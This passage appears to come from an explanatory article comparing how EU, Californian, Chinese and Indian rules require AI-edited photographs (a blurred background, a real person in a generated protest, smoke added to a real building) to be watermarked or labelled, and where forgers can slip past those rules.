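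Some editors redraw the whole picture, so if the teacher uses one to blur her kitchen, the pixels of her face change too. The Commission calls an alteration substantial if the system has "manipulated significantly" either the input data or its meaning, which is to be assessed case by case. A change too small for anyone to notice probably isn't substantial.

Because the exemption applies to each output separately, a cautious provider may find it easiest to mark everything. Ro Khanna's family photograph carried an OpenAI watermark after it was blurred for privacy, which suggests that OpenAI does something like this, even for edits that EU law would exempt.

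### A deep fake without a false face

The Act's definition of "deep fake" covers AI-generated or manipulated content that "resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. A photograph of a real town hall with generated smoke added can therefore be a deep fake even if nobody is in the picture.

The European Commission gives an example much like the protest picture, a manipulated image of two real footballers in front of a building that looks like a stadium. The labelling requirement can apply even if the deployer doesn't intend to deceive anyone. The test is whether the audience the deployer could reasonably foresee might take the picture as true, and that audience may include children or people who know little about AI.

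The word "existing" could have left a large gap in the law, because an invented protest has never existed. The Commission avoids this by interpreting the word to include anything that could plausibly exist. This interpretation suits the law's purpose but stretches the word's meaning, and a court might reject it. If it did, the outcome for the teacher and the town hall would probably be the same, since both are real. The outcome for a wholly generated stranger at an invented protest is less certain.

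Whether a replaced setting makes a photograph a deep fake depends on how the image is used. The Commission says that an advertisement may show a real car against a generated background without a label if it is unlikely to mislead people about the car. Film actors may likewise perform in front of a generated prairie. In journalism, however, substantial AI editing of a background may mislead readers about what happened. A real car at a generated junction could therefore need no label in a car advertisement but be a deep fake in a news report about a crash.

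The advertisement's picture may still need a mark, because the marking duty has a different test. The guidelines list obscuring or deleting a background among the edits that need no mark, but they do not list generating a new one. The car maker might therefore not have to label the picture for viewers, while the company that made the editing tool still has to mark the file.

The labelling rule is lighter for satire. Someone who puts a real politician into an obviously mocking scene must still disclose the use of AI, but may do so in a way that doesn't spoil the joke. If a work is both informative and creative, the ordinary rule applies.

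### What the code of practice asks of editors

Providers can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code, which the Commission published in June 2026 and later assessed as adequate. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) generally requires signatories to give images both digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark. The IPTC, the news industry's standards body, considers C2PA the only technology that meets the code's description of signed metadata.

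The code requires the metadata for a partial edit to record only whether the content is "AI-generated or manipulated". Signatories are "encouraged" but not required to add the type of operation, such as object removal, and their detection tools "may" report how much of the content AI changed and where. An editor could therefore comply and still give checkers the same result for a photograph of a real town hall with smoke added as for an image of an invented one.

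Even the optional information could mislead people. If the smoke fills 4% of the picture, a report of "4% AI" makes the edit sound trivial, although the smoke is all that makes the picture false. Editing software that redraws every pixel might report 100% for the same picture, although it shows the building accurately. A map of the meaningful changes would be more useful than either figure.

The code's rule on existing metadata may do more for partly genuine photographs. Signatories must, as far as is technically feasible, keep any metadata already in a file that a user uploads. If the teacher's phone signed her kitchen photograph, the protest picture should keep that record alongside the new mark, and a checker could learn that part of it came from a camera. Signatories may replace metadata in good faith to keep it accurate, but a provider could probably apply this exception more broadly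 than intended.

Bontcheva and colleagues do not require forensic detectors, which they considered too immature to meet the Act's standards. The detectors' poor results on small edits support that decision.

### California's rules for AI companies, platforms and cameras

California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, applies to companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users. The legislature passed it in 2024, and a year later AB 853 moved its start from 1 January to 2 August 2026, the date the EU's duties began. Covered companies must put a hidden disclosure in AI-generated images, let users add a visible one, and provide a free tool for checking whether their system made or altered a picture. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day of a violation counts as a separate one.

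The Act has no list of exempt edits, and its wording is awkward for partly generated pictures. The optional visible notice covers content that the system "created or altered", while the compulsory hidden one covers AI-generated content that the system "created". Most of the protest picture is new, so it almost certainly requires the hidden notice. The photograph of the town hall is less clear, because a company could argue that its tool merely altered it. However, the hidden notice must give the time of the content's "creation or alteration", which would make little sense if the rule excluded altered photographs.

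Whether the blurred kitchen needs a label depends on the software. An ordinary blur filter isn't generative AI, so the Act doesn't apply to it. If a generative editor redrew the room as a blur, it is again unclear whether the result counts as "created", and the case for disclosure is weaker.

From 1 January 2027, AB 853 will also require large platforms to check files for provenance data in a widely adopted format. They must tell users when that data reliably shows that AI generated or substantially altered a picture, or that a camera captured it, and they must not knowingly remove the data. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones must let users include a hidden record of the device and the time of capture. Once both duties apply, a platform could show that a camera captured the town hall and that AI changed the picture afterwards.

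### China and India

China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, build on its earlier rules for "deep synthesis", which covers image enhancement and repair as well as generation. AI services must put a hidden mark in what they generate or edit. They must also add a visible label if the result could confuse or mislead the public, as with manipulated faces, realistic scenes and other significant changes to content. The protest and the smoke should need both. The blur probably needs only the hidden mark, and even that depends on whether the tool counts as deep synthesis.

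People who publish such pictures in China must declare them, and platforms must also run their own checks. A platform labels a picture as AI-generated if it finds the hidden mark, as possibly AI-generated if only the user has declared it, and as suspected if it finds other traces of AI generation. These labels show how sure the platform is that AI was used, but not how much of the picture is false. A user may ask an AI service for a copy without the visible label, but the service must then keep a record of the request for at least six months.

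India changed its rules for online intermediaries in February 2026. The rules cover pictures created or altered by computer that look real and depict a person or event in a way that people could take for the real thing. Routine, good-faith editing is exempt if it doesn't materially change the meaning, so the blur needs no label or metadata. The protest and the smoke need a prominent label and, where feasible, embedded metadata. Services that offer editing tools must also try to block certain unlawful material, including deceptive pictures of a person's conduct or of an event that didn't happen. A deceptive version of the protest or smoke edit might therefore be forbidden altogether.

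India's definition isn't limited to AI, so it could cover the apparently cloned smoke plumes in the image of Ras Laffan in Qatar. Article 50, the California Act and China's measures would not apply if a forger had copied and pasted the smoke by hand. But India's definition focuses on people and events, so it probably leaves out a sofa stretched in a picture. The EU would count that edit as a deep fake if AI made it and buyers were likely to believe it.

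### The three edits compared

The table assumes that an AI tool made each edit and that the picture looks like an ordinary photograph. Uncertain answers have a question mark.

| Edit | EU | California | China | India |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blurred background | No mark or label | Hidden mark only if a generative model made the blur (?) | Hidden mark (?), no visible label (?) | Nothing |
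| Real person in a generated protest | Mark; also a label unless the use is purely personal | Hidden mark | Hidden mark and visible label | Label and metadata, or blocking if unlawful (?) |
| Smoke added to a real building | Mark; also a label unless the use is purely personal | Hidden mark (?) | Hidden mark and visible label (?) | Label and metadata, or blocking if unlawful (?) |

The blur could lose its exemption in the EU if it hid something important. For example, if a news photographer blurred a line of police behind the teacher, viewers would get a different idea of what was happening.

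The duties fall on different people:

| | Maker of the AI tool | Person who publishes the picture | Platform |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU | Marks the output | Labels deep fakes made with AI for professional use | No duty under Article 50 |
| California | Marks the output and offers a visible label | No duty under this Act | Displays provenance data from 2027 |
| China | Marks the output and labels it if it could mislead | Declares it | Checks and labels it |
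| India | Labels the output and adds metadata | Declares it on large platforms | Checks the declaration and labels it |

In the EU, passing on somebody else's deep fake doesn't make a newspaper or platform a deployer. The newsrooms that received the SalamPix pictures through photo agencies would have had no duty under Article 50 to label them, even if the pictures had dated from after August. The Digital Services Act fills some of this gap by listing prominent markings among the measures that very large platforms may use against systemic risks. These markings can cover false pictures made without AI.

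### Why a forger may ignore the rules

The widest gap in the EU's labelling duty is the exclusion for private use. According to heise online's *AI Transparency*, the Commission's draft would have required a label on private creations that could influence political opinion once people shared them on social platforms. The final guidelines instead exclude from the Act deep fakes that individuals make "in their personal capacity" and spread on social media. Article 50 therefore doesn't require someone who adds smoke to a photograph of the town hall as a private hoax to label it, even if it is widely shared.

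The exclusion might even cover the driver who submits the junction picture to an insurer. The European Commission treats an activity as professional if it brings regular economic benefit, which a single false claim does not. This hardly matters in practice, because the claim would still be fraud, and a driver willing to risk prosecution is unlikely to add a label that reveals the edit.

Professional forgers must label their deep fakes or face fines of up to €15 million or, for companies, 3% of worldwide turnover if that is higher. For small businesses, the limit is the lower of the two. The duty formally extends to people abroad who post deep fakes on the open internet, but an authority has to identify the forger before it can fine anyone, and it may never be able to identify who runs an anonymous account outside the EU.

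Regulators put the first duty on the companies that provide the tools. The Commission expects these providers to build marking into their systems so that it works without the user having to know the law or do anything. In its example, a family that puts a deep fake on its Christmas card doesn't have to label it, though the company whose software made the deep fake still has to mark it.

There is already some evidence that marking by default works on careless users. The picture with the enlarged fire near Erbil airport and the sharpened picture of the pilot in Kuwait both still carried Google's watermark, months before the EU's duty began. Fact-checkers should get more such leads as more companies adopt default marking.

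Marking will do much less against a forger who plans ahead. The Act covers open-source AI systems, but a provider that releases only a model or another component has no duty under Article 50. A forger who runs such a model at home can leave out the marking step, or paste the smoke in by hand. Widespread marking could also make unmarked forgeries more credible, as visible labels did in the experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues.

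A mark also helps only if somebody looks for it. The EU encourages platforms to preserve marks and show them to users, but the AI Act doesn't require it. Until California's platform rule begins in January, a person in either place who scrolls past the picture of the smoking town hall may see no sign that its file carries a mark.
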